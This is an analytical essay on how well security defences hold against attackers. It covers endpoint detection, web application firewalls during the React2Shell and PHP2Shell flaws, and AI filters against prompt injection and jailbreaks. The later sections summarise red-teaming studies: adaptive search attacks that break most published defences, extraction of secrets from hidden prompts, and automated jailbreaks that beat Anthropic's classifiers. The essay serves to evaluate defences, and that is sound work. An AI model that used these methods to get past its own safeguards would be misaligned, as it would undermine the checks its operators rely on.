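This means little without knowing how many of the firms that escaped Akira also had a leading product. Suppose 90 per cent of all the insured firms had one. Firms without one would then be six times as likely to become victims as firms with one. If only half of all the firms had one, firms with one would be one and a half times as likely to become victims as firms without. The Hacker News' *Endpoint Detection & Response Is Now Table Stakes* (2026) reports a survey by Bitdefender, a security company, in which 97.7 per cent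 of respondents used EDR. That makes the first, more encouraging case more plausible, though the survey was not limited to leading products and its respondents may not resemble At-Bay's customers.

Incident investigations show more about how attackers get through. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. In 29 per cent of them, some of the victim's systems had no protection installed. About 67 per cent of root causes involved identity, such as stolen or guessed passwords. An intruder who logs in as an employee and uses ordinary remote access software may leave no malicious file for a scanner to find, and an allowlist would let the same software run. Sophos does recommend a small version of Ranum's idea, blocking the programming language Python on computers where nobody needs it, because a popular set of attack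 tools depends on it. These cases all come from organisations that needed help, so they can't show how often protection worked.

Laboratory tests have also changed, but they still leave out much of this. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) tested products against one 14-step attack and certified those that met its standard. The products were set only to detect, so the test could not show whether they would have stopped the attack. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) criticises laboratory attacks as simple and lacking variety, and adds that suppliers sometimes know about them beforehand and can adjust their products.

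Detecting an attack is of little use if nobody is on duty to respond. Sophos found that attackers launched 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours. According to At-Bay, the only Akira victims to avoid full encryption had a leading EDR product and people monitoring it around the clock. At-Bay sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in the finding, and firms that pay for it may also be better protected in other ways.

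## Do web application firewalls buy time or delay repairs?

A web application firewall (WAF) filters traffic to a website and blocks requests that resemble known attacks. No one can stop new malware from appearing, but a site's owner could completely fix many of the flaws that a WAF shields. The WAF may protect the site until the owner fixes them, or it may lead the owner to leave them unfixed.

### What a WAF reads

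When somebody opens a page or submits a form, the browser sends the website a request containing an address, some headers (labelled lines that describe the request) and often a body of text or files. A web application firewall (WAF) checks these against its rules before they reach the website's own software. Some WAFs also check what the site sends back, which can stop exposed data from leaving even when the WAF has missed the attack itself. Cloudflare (2026), which relays and filters traffic for many websites, wrote such rules in October for two flaws in the programming language PHP.

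The WAF and the website are separate programs and may interpret the same request differently. Web formats allow several ways of writing the same thing, and programs vary in how they handle untidy input. If the WAF treats a request as an ordinary form but the application treats it as a command, the attack gets through. F5's WAF converts requests to a standard form before checking them, which removes some of these differences. To remove them all, a WAF would have to interpret every request exactly as the application does, including the application's mistakes.

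An attacker can also get through when the WAF and the server read the request the same way. *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, by the security researchers maple3142 and Ginoah, presents ten ways past the WAF of the hosting company Vercel. Five relied on the two programs reading requests differently. The other five used a new route through the application's code that the WAF's rules did not yet cover.

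### Virtual patches

A virtual patch is a WAF rule that blocks requests that look like attempts to exploit one known flaw. It leaves the flawed code unchanged. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026) explains why a site might need one. Before upgrading, a company may have to test that its website still works, agree on a time to take it offline, or wait for a hosting provider to supply the new version. Meanwhile, a WAF company can send one rule to all its customers at once.

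A virtual patch is a filter, so it works only on attacks that its rule matches. For some flaws nobody can write a useful rule, for example when the hostile request looks just like a normal one. Cloudflare warned in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) that its WAF could not block attacks on several newly disclosed flaws, and urged customers not to rely on it alone.

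### WhiteHat's 76 organisations

WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013) provides some evidence about delay. WhiteHat tested websites for flaws, and in February 2013 it asked customers about their security practices during the previous year. It matched 76 organisations' answers to the serious vulnerabilities it had found on their sites. Across all its customers, the average site had 56 serious vulnerabilities, and owners resolved 61 per cent of them, taking 193 days on average.

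Fifty-five per cent of the organisations had a WAF. The table compares them with the rest, and also compares organisations by their other practices and by whether they had suffered a breach.

| Organisations that | Serious vulnerabilities | Time to resolve | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| had a WAF | 11% more | 8% slower | 7% lower |
| scanned their source code for flaws | 15% more | 26% slower | 4% lower |
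| used centralised security controls | 64% more | 27% slower | 9% higher |
| trained programmers in security | 40% fewer | 59% faster | 12% lower |
| had suffered a breach | 51% fewer | 18% faster | 4% higher |

WhiteHat suggested that some customers might be overconfident in their WAF. A manager who trusts the WAF to block attacks may assign programmers to new features instead of repairs, which would explain why repairs were slower and fewer. Overconfidence less easily explains why these sites would have more vulnerabilities to begin with, unless the programmers also became less careful.

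WhiteHat also suggested that these organisations had bought a WAF because their figures were poor. This reverse causation accounts for every figure in the row, because a company with many flaws and slow repairs has the most to gain from a filter. Some organisations may have had neither motive, since payment-card rules encouraged retailers to install WAFs.

The table can mislead about cause. Organisations that had suffered a breach had about half as many vulnerabilities as the others, but having fewer vulnerabilities is not a plausible cause of a breach. WhiteHat guessed that companies start taking security seriously after a breach, though it also considered bad luck and deliberate targeting. The survey did not record whether the breach or the lower vulnerability count came first, and the WAF row has the same problem.

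Source code scanning gives another reason to doubt the overconfidence explanation. A scanner finds flaws but blocks no attacks, so a manager has little reason to treat it as a substitute for repairs. Yet organisations that used one had even more vulnerabilities than WAF owners and resolved them more slowly. Perhaps organisations in trouble buy security products of every kind. Overconfidence is still possible, because a company can also trust a scanner too much, and WhiteHat suspected that companies placed too much trust in centralised controls.

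WhiteHat counted a vulnerability as resolved when the owner had blocked it with a WAF rule, even if the flawed code was still there. WAF owners who used these virtual patches promptly should therefore have looked faster than other organisations. WAF owners as a group looked slower, which suggests that many were not using them. In most industries, only about a third of organisations had a WAF that was blocking attacks. Others had one that only monitored traffic or that they were still setting up. The figures also don't show how long WAF owners took to repair the code, which may have been longer than the times in the table.

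The comparison covers about 42 organisations with a WAF and 34 without, so a few unusual ones could produce differences this small. A better study would follow the same organisations from before they bought a WAF. If their repairs were already slow, the WAF did not cause the delay. Better still, it would compare how quickly the same company repaired flaws with a virtual patch and similar flaws without one.

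### How much delay would cancel the benefit?

Suppose the overconfidence reading is right, and the WAF caused both the extra vulnerabilities and the slower repairs. The organisation may still come out ahead. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the expected number of successful ones is proportional to

N × T × (1 − c),

where N is the number of vulnerabilities, T is how long each stays open, and c is the share of attacks that the WAF blocks. With WhiteHat's figures, N × T rises by a factor of 1.11 × 1.08, or about 1.2. The WAF makes up for this if c is above 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 per cent. If the WAF caused only the 8 per cent delay, which is about 15 days on an average of 193, it would need to block just over 7 per cent.

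A WAF in monitoring mode blocks nothing, so its owner gets no protection in return for any delay in repairs. The formula also leaves out flaws that nobody ever repairs, and it assumes that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who has found a way past the WAF can keep using it until someone fixes either the WAF's rules or the flaw, so delay does more harm against a persistent attacker than against automated scans.

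WhiteHat found that organisations with a WAF suffered breaches about as often as those without. But only about 17 of the 76 organisations reported a breach, too few to detect a moderate benefit or harm.

### Twenty ways past one WAF

React2Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2025, was a much harder test for WAFs. It affected React, a widely used library for building websites, and Next.js, a framework built on React that Vercel maintains. An attacker could run commands on a website's server by sending a single request, without logging in.

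According to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, the React team published the flaw and its fix four days after a developer reported it. Vercel and other large providers used those days to prepare defences. Cloudflare (2025) had its WAF rules working the day before the announcement and saw no attempts to exploit the flaw between then and the announcement. So both the rules and the fix were available when most attackers learned of the flaw, and the WAF only had to protect sites until their owners upgraded.

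The owners had little time to update. Attempted attacks began within hours of the announcement, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*, and a working exploit was public after about 30 hours, according to the discoverer's website, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Trend Micro, a security company, later counted nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality, some with features for getting past WAFs. In its first post, Cloudflare had told customers they were "automatically protected", but strongly recommended that they update at once. The company then had to add another rule for attacks that got around the original one.

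Vercel offered up to $50,000 to anyone who could show a new way past its WAF. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) says that 116 researchers took part, and that the company paid out over $1 million and updated the WAF 20 times in 48 hours. CyberScoop reported 20 distinct bypasses. In an account quoted by the forum user mtlynch in *The React2Shell Story and What Happened Next.js*, one of the flaw's discoverers put the number at 23, including five that she and a colleague had found.

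This adaptive test, which gave attackers ample resources, showed that skilled people could get past the WAF repeatedly. It also improved the WAF because each report let Vercel block that method for every customer. Nobody knows how many bypasses went unreported, and a criminal who expected to earn more than $50,000 from one would have had good reason not to report it.

### What Vercel measured

Vercel said that its WAF had blocked over 6 million attempts to exploit vulnerable sites, 2.3 million of them in one 24-hour period. This doesn't show how good the WAF was, because the count would be the same whether it had missed 60,000 attempts (about 1 per cent) or six (about one in a million). Cloudflare's rules matched 582 million requests in nine days, but this mostly reflects how much traffic Cloudflare carries. The most common label on those requests belonged to a security scanning tool, so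 many may have come from people checking for the flaw rather than exploiting it.

Judging a WAF requires knowing what it missed, and Vercel had an unusually good way to find out. It had changed the systems that run its customers' sites so that an attack that got past the WAF still could not run commands. Malte Ubl of Vercel, posting as cramforce, explained that having two layers let the company measure the WAF's performance. Any attack that reaches the inner layer must have passed the WAF, so Vercel can count the misses there.

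Vercel concluded "with high confidence" from these data that the WAF had been "extraordinarily effective". Vercel was judging its own product, and the phrase could describe a miss rate of one in a thousand or one in a million. A buyer would want to know how many attempts reached the inner layer, when Vercel began counting, and whether the count included attempts by the researchers it was paying. The count would also omit any attack that the inner layer did not recognise.

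Even a precise rate would describe only the attacks people happened to send, most of which were probably automated. A WAF can stop nearly all of those and still fail against somebody who spends a weekend looking for a hole. Both findings about Vercel's WAF can therefore be true, since it may have blocked almost everything aimed at it while having at least 20 holes.

The inner layer made those holes much less dangerous for Vercel's customers. An engineer posting as jrsyo, whose team applied the change to a vast number of older sites, wrote that bypassing the WAF "wasn't the end of the world for us". A company running its own unrepaired server behind only a WAF would not have had that second layer. CyberScoop reports that attacks had directly affected more than 60 organisations by mid-December, but doesn't say how many had a WAF.

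Vercel also tried to stop customers from treating its WAF as a reason not to upgrade. Its *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) called upgrading "the only complete fix" and said that WAF rules could never guarantee full coverage. Vercel refused to publish new versions of sites that still used the vulnerable software, showed owners a warning, and released a tool that made the upgrade for them. These steps probably sped up repairs, but neither the bulletin nor CyberScoop's report compares how quickly protected and unprotected customers upgraded. React2Shell is therefore weak evidence about whether a WAF delays repairs, although it is good evidence about what a WAF can block.

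### The hours before the PHP patch

The repair for React2Shell was ready before the public knew of the flaw. In October 2026, the public learned of PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, before repairs were available. CrowdSec cites an estimate that PHP runs roughly 70 per cent of websites. On 20 October, PHP's developers announced that they would release repairs at 14:00 UTC the next day, but details of the flaws leaked before then, along with claims of a working exploit.

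In *Responding to php2shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*, Helme (2026) describes what his company, Report URI, did while it waited. According to the leaked account, the problem was in a feature that shows the progress of file uploads, so the company turned that feature off. The account might have been wrong, but every version of the story involved the type of request that browsers use to upload files. The company therefore also blocked all such requests within Cloudflare's network, before they reached Report URI's servers. Anybody who tried to upload a file got a message saying uploads were temporarily disabled.

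This rule was much cruder than an ordinary virtual patch. It blocked every upload, harmless or hostile, so rewording an attack didn't help attackers if they still had to send it as an upload. Report URI could accept the loss of legitimate uploads for a few hours, but a photo-sharing site might not have been able to accept it for even one hour.

Geniar (2026), in *PHP CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*, recommended similar steps but warned, "Nobody has proven that they stop the exploit". He had checked that the setting turned off the suspect feature but could not test it against the real attack. The AI tools Claude and Codex had written most of his advice because time was short.

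The danger before the repair was released was real, though its size is unclear. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the earliest attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that a security company's decoy servers received their first request resembling the exploit about 16 hours before the release. Over two days, the decoys received such requests from only nine addresses. The decoys could not be broken into, so they recorded only attempts, not successful attacks.

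Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the repairs came out. Helme had expected this, because a repair shows attackers exactly where the flaw is. Temporary rules may therefore have mattered most after 14:00 on 21 October, for sites whose owners had not yet installed the new version. Sites on old versions of PHP had a harder problem, because the flaws went back to version 5.4 but PHP's developers repaired only version 8.2 and later. OffSeq lists adapted repairs for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but none for older versions.

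Kerner (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell explained* that organisations around the world rushed to install the repairs. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Limited damage could not settle the question, because temporary firewall rules, fast upgrades or a shortage of capable attackers could each have been the cause.

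### When a stopgap helps

A stopgap is easiest to justify when a repair exists or is on its way, and somebody has set a date for installing it. Report URI knew the hour at which PHP's developers would release the repair. An owner running PHP 5.4 could use a WAF too, but for that owner the repair is a move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting much of the website. Unless the owner sets a date for the move, the "temporary" rule is in effect permanent. The next flaw, which may come soon, will then need another rule. By 20 November Cloudflare (2026) was already describing WAF protections for another critical flaw in PHP.

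Somebody also has to track whether the repair happens. With Report URI's crude rule, customers would complain until uploads worked again. A precise virtual patch is easier to forget, because it blocks attacks while the website works normally, and nobody is inconvenienced enough to ask about the underlying flaw. Each virtual patch therefore needs a named person responsible for the real repair, a deadline, and a manager who is told if the deadline is missed. The rule should stay in place after a missed deadline, since removing it would expose the site's users to attack because of the owner's delay.

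Tracking should continue until someone has checked that the repair worked. Security researchers who examined React after React2Shell found further flaws, and the first repair for one of them was incomplete. Cloudflare's WAF rule for that flaw also covered the gap the repair left, so a company that switched the rule off on the day it upgraded would have done so too early.

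## How well do AI filters hold against attackers who adapt?

Most AI filters fail against an attacker who can study the defence and keep trying, though a few have made attacks much slower or more expensive. Prompt injection and jailbreaks have no complete fix, so the filters have to hold for as long as people use the model. A web application firewall often has to hold only until someone fixes the website behind it.

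### The main defences

Suppose a company's AI assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The simplest defence is to tell the model in its prompt to ignore any commands in an email. Some developers also repeat the real task after the email, so that the model reads it last. The company can mark the email as outside text, for instance with special symbols at each end, and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. All three defences rely on the model obeying the company rather than the email, and it may not.

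Training changes the model itself. The developer collects known attacks and adjusts the model until it ignores them and carries on with the task.

A detector is a separate model that checks the email before the assistant reads it, or the assistant's answer before anyone acts on it, and blocks whatever looks hostile. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), a post by engineers at the software company Red Hat, explains why the detector is usually weaker than the assistant. It has to judge every message quickly, and a detector as powerful as the assistant would make each request slower and more expensive.

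### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organisations.

One of the researchers' automated attacks was a search. A model wrote a candidate attack, software ran it against the defended system, and a second model scored how close it came to succeeding. The first model then wrote new versions of the best attempts. Against other defences, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for getting closer to success. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to hijack defended agents and could watch the agents' reasoning and actions.

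Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks such as handling bank payments and office messages. Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks text by its source, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. Fixed attacks had succeeded against them in as few as 1 per cent of cases, but the search succeeded against both in more than 95 per cent. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the search. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent. Between them, the contestants beat every challenge.

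These percentages are per scenario, not per attempt, so they don't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would get through.

The researchers also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt, though a real attacker rarely would. Knowing how a defence worked helped too, but less than might be expected against MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. The search beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 95 per cent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

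Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence was effective, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the sense cryptographers use. That standard is right for an agent that controls a company's payments but too strict for a tool that summarises newsletters, since hardly anybody would pay for a day on a cluster to corrupt a summary.

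They also concede that detectors are easy to install and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". This matters because most of the injections Google found on public web pages looked like experiments or pranks.

### A smaller gap on smaller models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, all of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested. The comparison used the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for static attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

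The two averages come from different sets of cases. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take far more resources to run, so they tried those on only 40 cases that they had picked for being vulnerable. Static attacks would probably have done better on those 40 as well, so some of the 20-point gap may be due to the selection. Buyers still have reason to be wary of the ranking of defences, because PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest in the static test, yet adaptive attacks succeeded against them in up to half of the cases.

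He and colleagues think these defences check the wrong thing. Each one looks for signs of an attack in the outside text or in the model's reaction to it, but the attacker writes that text and can change how it looks without changing what it achieves. The attacker can't change the user's request, so the researchers trained an agent to check whether each action follows from that request. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded in less than 10 per cent of cases.

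The result is promising, but the defence's developers chose the attacks themselves, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests. The check would also do little about a false account number on an invoice that the user did ask the agent to pay.

Newer commercial models do better in public contests, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues found that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably hijack models that had seemed robust (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026).

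### The check that held

Some companies put passwords or access codes in the hidden instructions they give a chatbot. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine set-ups kept three such secrets. An attacking model, acting as the user, sent ten prompts in each round, saw the replies and revised its prompts, for up to 500 rounds. The table shows when each defence suffered a severe leak, defined as a reply scoring at least 0.9 out of 1. A reply that reveals all three secrets scores 0.9.

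| Defence | Round of first severe leak | Attacks sent by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Marking the user's input as data | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |
| Checking the output in application code | none in 500 | none in 5,000 |

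The order of the first five could change in a repeat, since each figure seems to come from a single run. The length of the test mattered more. After 25 rounds all five had begun to leak, but none severely, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the worst leaks.

The output check uses ordinary, deterministic software to compare each reply with the hidden instructions and block any reply that contains part of them. It works the same way whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do. Nothing leaked in six runs of 500 rounds, whether the check was used alone or with the other defences. The paper counts these runs as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

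It worked because the programmer knew exactly which strings of text must not get out. The researchers also scored leaks mainly by searching for those strings, so a reply that conveyed a secret in some other form could have passed the check and counted as no leak. Nobody can write a list of strings that covers "help with making a poison" or "an email the user would not have wanted to send". Even for passwords, it is better to keep them out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend, because a model can't reveal a password it never received.

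Most of the authors work at Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools. The paper also says that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, which slightly overstates its results. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored only 0.1. A single secret would have scored 0.3, so the combined defences, though imperfect, protected the secrets in this test. Nasr and colleagues got past several detectors at once using other attacks, so a company can't count on the same result.

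### The same attack, thousands of times

Developers such as OpenAI train their agents on attacks they have found themselves. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a November study by the team behind the June one, reports that training on a larger collection of attacks often failed to produce a stronger agent.

The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 per cent. The researchers trained copies of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tried three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B and used two training methods, reinforcement learning and imitation of correct behaviour. The table shows each agent's result against the new attack that worked best on it.

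| Model and training method | Attacks collected by RL-Hammer | Attacks collected by PISmith | Tasks hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Tasks hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

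The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. But only the first difference is large, and on Llama the two collections were almost the same size, so the comparisons there are weak evidence about whether size helps. The safer conclusion is that thousands of extra attacks did not reliably help, so a developer who advertises the number of attacks has not shown that the agent is stronger.

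He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept finding the same few attacks. Rewarding a tool for each success doesn't encourage it to find a second method once the first one works. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that superficial changes could earn that reward. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by strategy, both collections soon stopped adding new strategies. If they are right, the bigger collection contained more copies of the same attacks without covering more strategies, as Zorz (2026) argues in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

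A tester can report the variety of successful attacks separately from the success rate. *AutoPI* (2026) defines coverage as the share of known techniques that an attacker uses successfully at least once. An attacker who succeeds in many scenarios with only one technique has a high success rate but low coverage.

Counting minor variants of a jailbreak separately also distorts cost estimates, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind a model ranking by the research non-profit FAR.AI. Suppose a tester spends $10,000 and finds one jailbreak and 99 minor variants of it. The average cost is $100 per jailbreak, but someone starting from nothing might have to spend thousands to find the first.

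Training can also make an agent worse at its job. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 per cent of ordinary tasks before imitation training and about 16 per cent after it. A low hijacking rate is less impressive when the agent completes so few of its tasks.

He and colleagues therefore built a tool that earns an extra reward for new strategies, and they trained agents to resist attacks while finishing the task. On the three models tested this way, attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times then succeeded in at most 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. Zorz reports that Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent before.

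### What theory rules out

Like Cohen's proof about virus scanners, several theorems show that AI filters can't be perfect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads prompts and runs much faster than the model it guards. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. In outline:

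1. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary.
2. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, and it obeys the request.
3. The filter has too little time to solve it, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.
4. The filter must therefore let the hostile prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that there are a great many innocent prompts among which to hide the hostile one. It also assumes a model built to solve such puzzles and follow the instructions inside, which makes the attack easy. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that some possible models can't be protected by any fast external filter, but it gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need to get past the filter on a real product. Red Hat therefore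 goes too far in its post when it says researchers have proved that guardrails will always be vulnerable.

Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It assumes a malicious model and a kind of harmful answer that the filter cannot efficiently recognise, such as a business plan whose bad effects appear only when somebody carries it out.

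In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already found a limit that applies even to strong filters. Suppose a filter must block every answer with a forbidden meaning, including coded answers the user can decode. For any innocent-looking answer, some code would turn a forbidden text into exactly that answer. Without information about which codes the user has, the filter could guarantee that it blocks every forbidden answer only by blocking all answers.

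This assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes, although extra tools can reduce them. It also assumes that the filter sees only the answer and must be certain. A real filter can also read the request, and can block an answer that is probably harmful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by limiting access and monitoring users.

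### What attackers have to spend

Since no filter is perfect, it is more useful to measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this by having experts attack companies' models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested.

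However, attacks had come to require more work. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known flaw that unlocked help with biological misuse in one model. Getting the same result from a model released six months later required more than 7 hours and a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Those two models are not typical. AISI found that some recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Protection also varies by subject. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads AISI's red team, compares jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. His team later took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). General ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in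 models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much work developers do on their defences. That work counts for less with open-weight models, because users can run them on their own computers and switch the filters off.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a single defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version. The company listed harmful and acceptable kinds of content, used a model to generate examples of each, and trained one detector for prompts and another for answers.

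In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that design and three successors. They asked testers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts a method as a serious success if it got answers to at least six of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

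| System | Attempts | Serious successes | Successes per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One detector that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap detector first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The original answer detector checked answers without the request, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. This is close to the weakness that Glukhov and colleagues had described, and giving one detector both the request and the answer reduced it. The final version starts with a low-compute check on the guarded model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues' theorems don't cover such a check, because they concern filters outside the model. In a month's trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, compared with 0.38 per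 cent for the original system in an earlier trial, so the extra protection didn't come from refusing more requests.

Testers succeeded once in 198,000 attempts against the final version, which is too little evidence to show that it is better than the others. At the original design's rate, they would have averaged 3.7 successes in that many attempts, and if attempts were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Together the three newer systems had 8 successes in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. That is better evidence of progress, although the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

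Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious success took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions. Outside experts had completely broken the previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced that an automated attack had beaten Anthropic's classifiers, which human testers had beaten only once in more than 3,700 hours. Hours of human testing are therefore a poor guide to how long a defence will last against attackers who can automate.

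An attacker who does get through may also receive worse help. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, which normally scored 74 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, scored 32 and 49 per cent under two kinds of jailbreak. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage to the answers.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using the company's automated toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

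These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI says a good result is "not a certificate of safety". It withheld some attacks, and says an expert could find ten times as many jailbreaks for some models. According to the technical report, the automated grader missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would make that model look safer than it is.

Strong filters on one model achieve less when other models' filters are easy to break. Somebody who wants help with a weapon and can't get it from Claude can try Grok, so Anthropic's filters make things harder only for people who need something the less protected models can't provide. With prompt injection, however, an attacker who wants a particular company's money has to get past the agent that company uses, so a company that chooses a well-defended model benefits directly.

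## Does a partial defence make people less careful?

Feeling protected leads some people to take more risks. But in most fields researchers have studied, the extra risk cancels only part of the protection, if it appears at all. Hardly anyone has tested this directly for AI filters, though critics say the filters create false confidence.

### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

Sander Schulhoff makes the bluntest version of the accusation in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He ran HackAPrompt, a prompt injection contest that collected over 600,000 attacks. He argues that guardrails don't protect the companies that buy them and "likely make you overconfident".

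By his count, the number of possible prompts an attacker could send to a model like GPT-5 is a one followed by a million zeros. A guardrail that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let through a one followed by 999,998 zeros, more than anyone could ever test.

The huge number of possible attacks doesn't by itself make a guardrail's miss rate hard to measure. If a tester drew 1,000 attacks at random and the guardrail missed ten, the true miss rate would almost certainly be close to 1 per cent, however many attacks exist. A vast number of possibilities can also help the defender, as it does when someone tries to guess a long password. The main difficulty is that attackers don't choose prompts at random, but look for ones that work and learn from the ones that fail.

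Schulhoff's complaint about testing is better supported. Vendors usually rely on static tests, using attacks that people wrote to beat other models. He worked with Nasr and colleagues on the retest in which adaptive attacks broke most of the defences. But they also accepted in the paper that detectors can stop some unsophisticated attacks, so his claim that "guardrails don't work" goes further than his own evidence.

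He also says that guardrails don't deter attackers, because the people in his live challenges kept going even when a guardrail slowed them down. But people enter such contests to break things. The contest in the retest offered prizes, and nobody risked arrest by trying. A criminal can give up when an attack costs more than it earns, or look for an easier victim. Contests are good evidence that determined people get through, but they don't show how many people would make the effort.

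These arguments don't address what buyers believe. Schulhoff's account of that is a sales story he calls "somewhat speculative", in which a vendor shows a company's head of security that the company's AI models will misbehave, then sells a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack. He also reports that industry insiders doubt how well the products work. Their doubts make it more likely that vendors exaggerate, but customers may have doubts too.

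Schulhoff thinks that in 99 per cent of cases companies needn't worry about these attacks. A chatbot without access to data or tools can do little harm that its user couldn't do with another chatbot. If he is right, most overconfident buyers are wasting money but not putting anyone in danger. His main exception is an agent that can both read and send email. With such an agent, a manager who trusted the filter too much could cause a serious leak.

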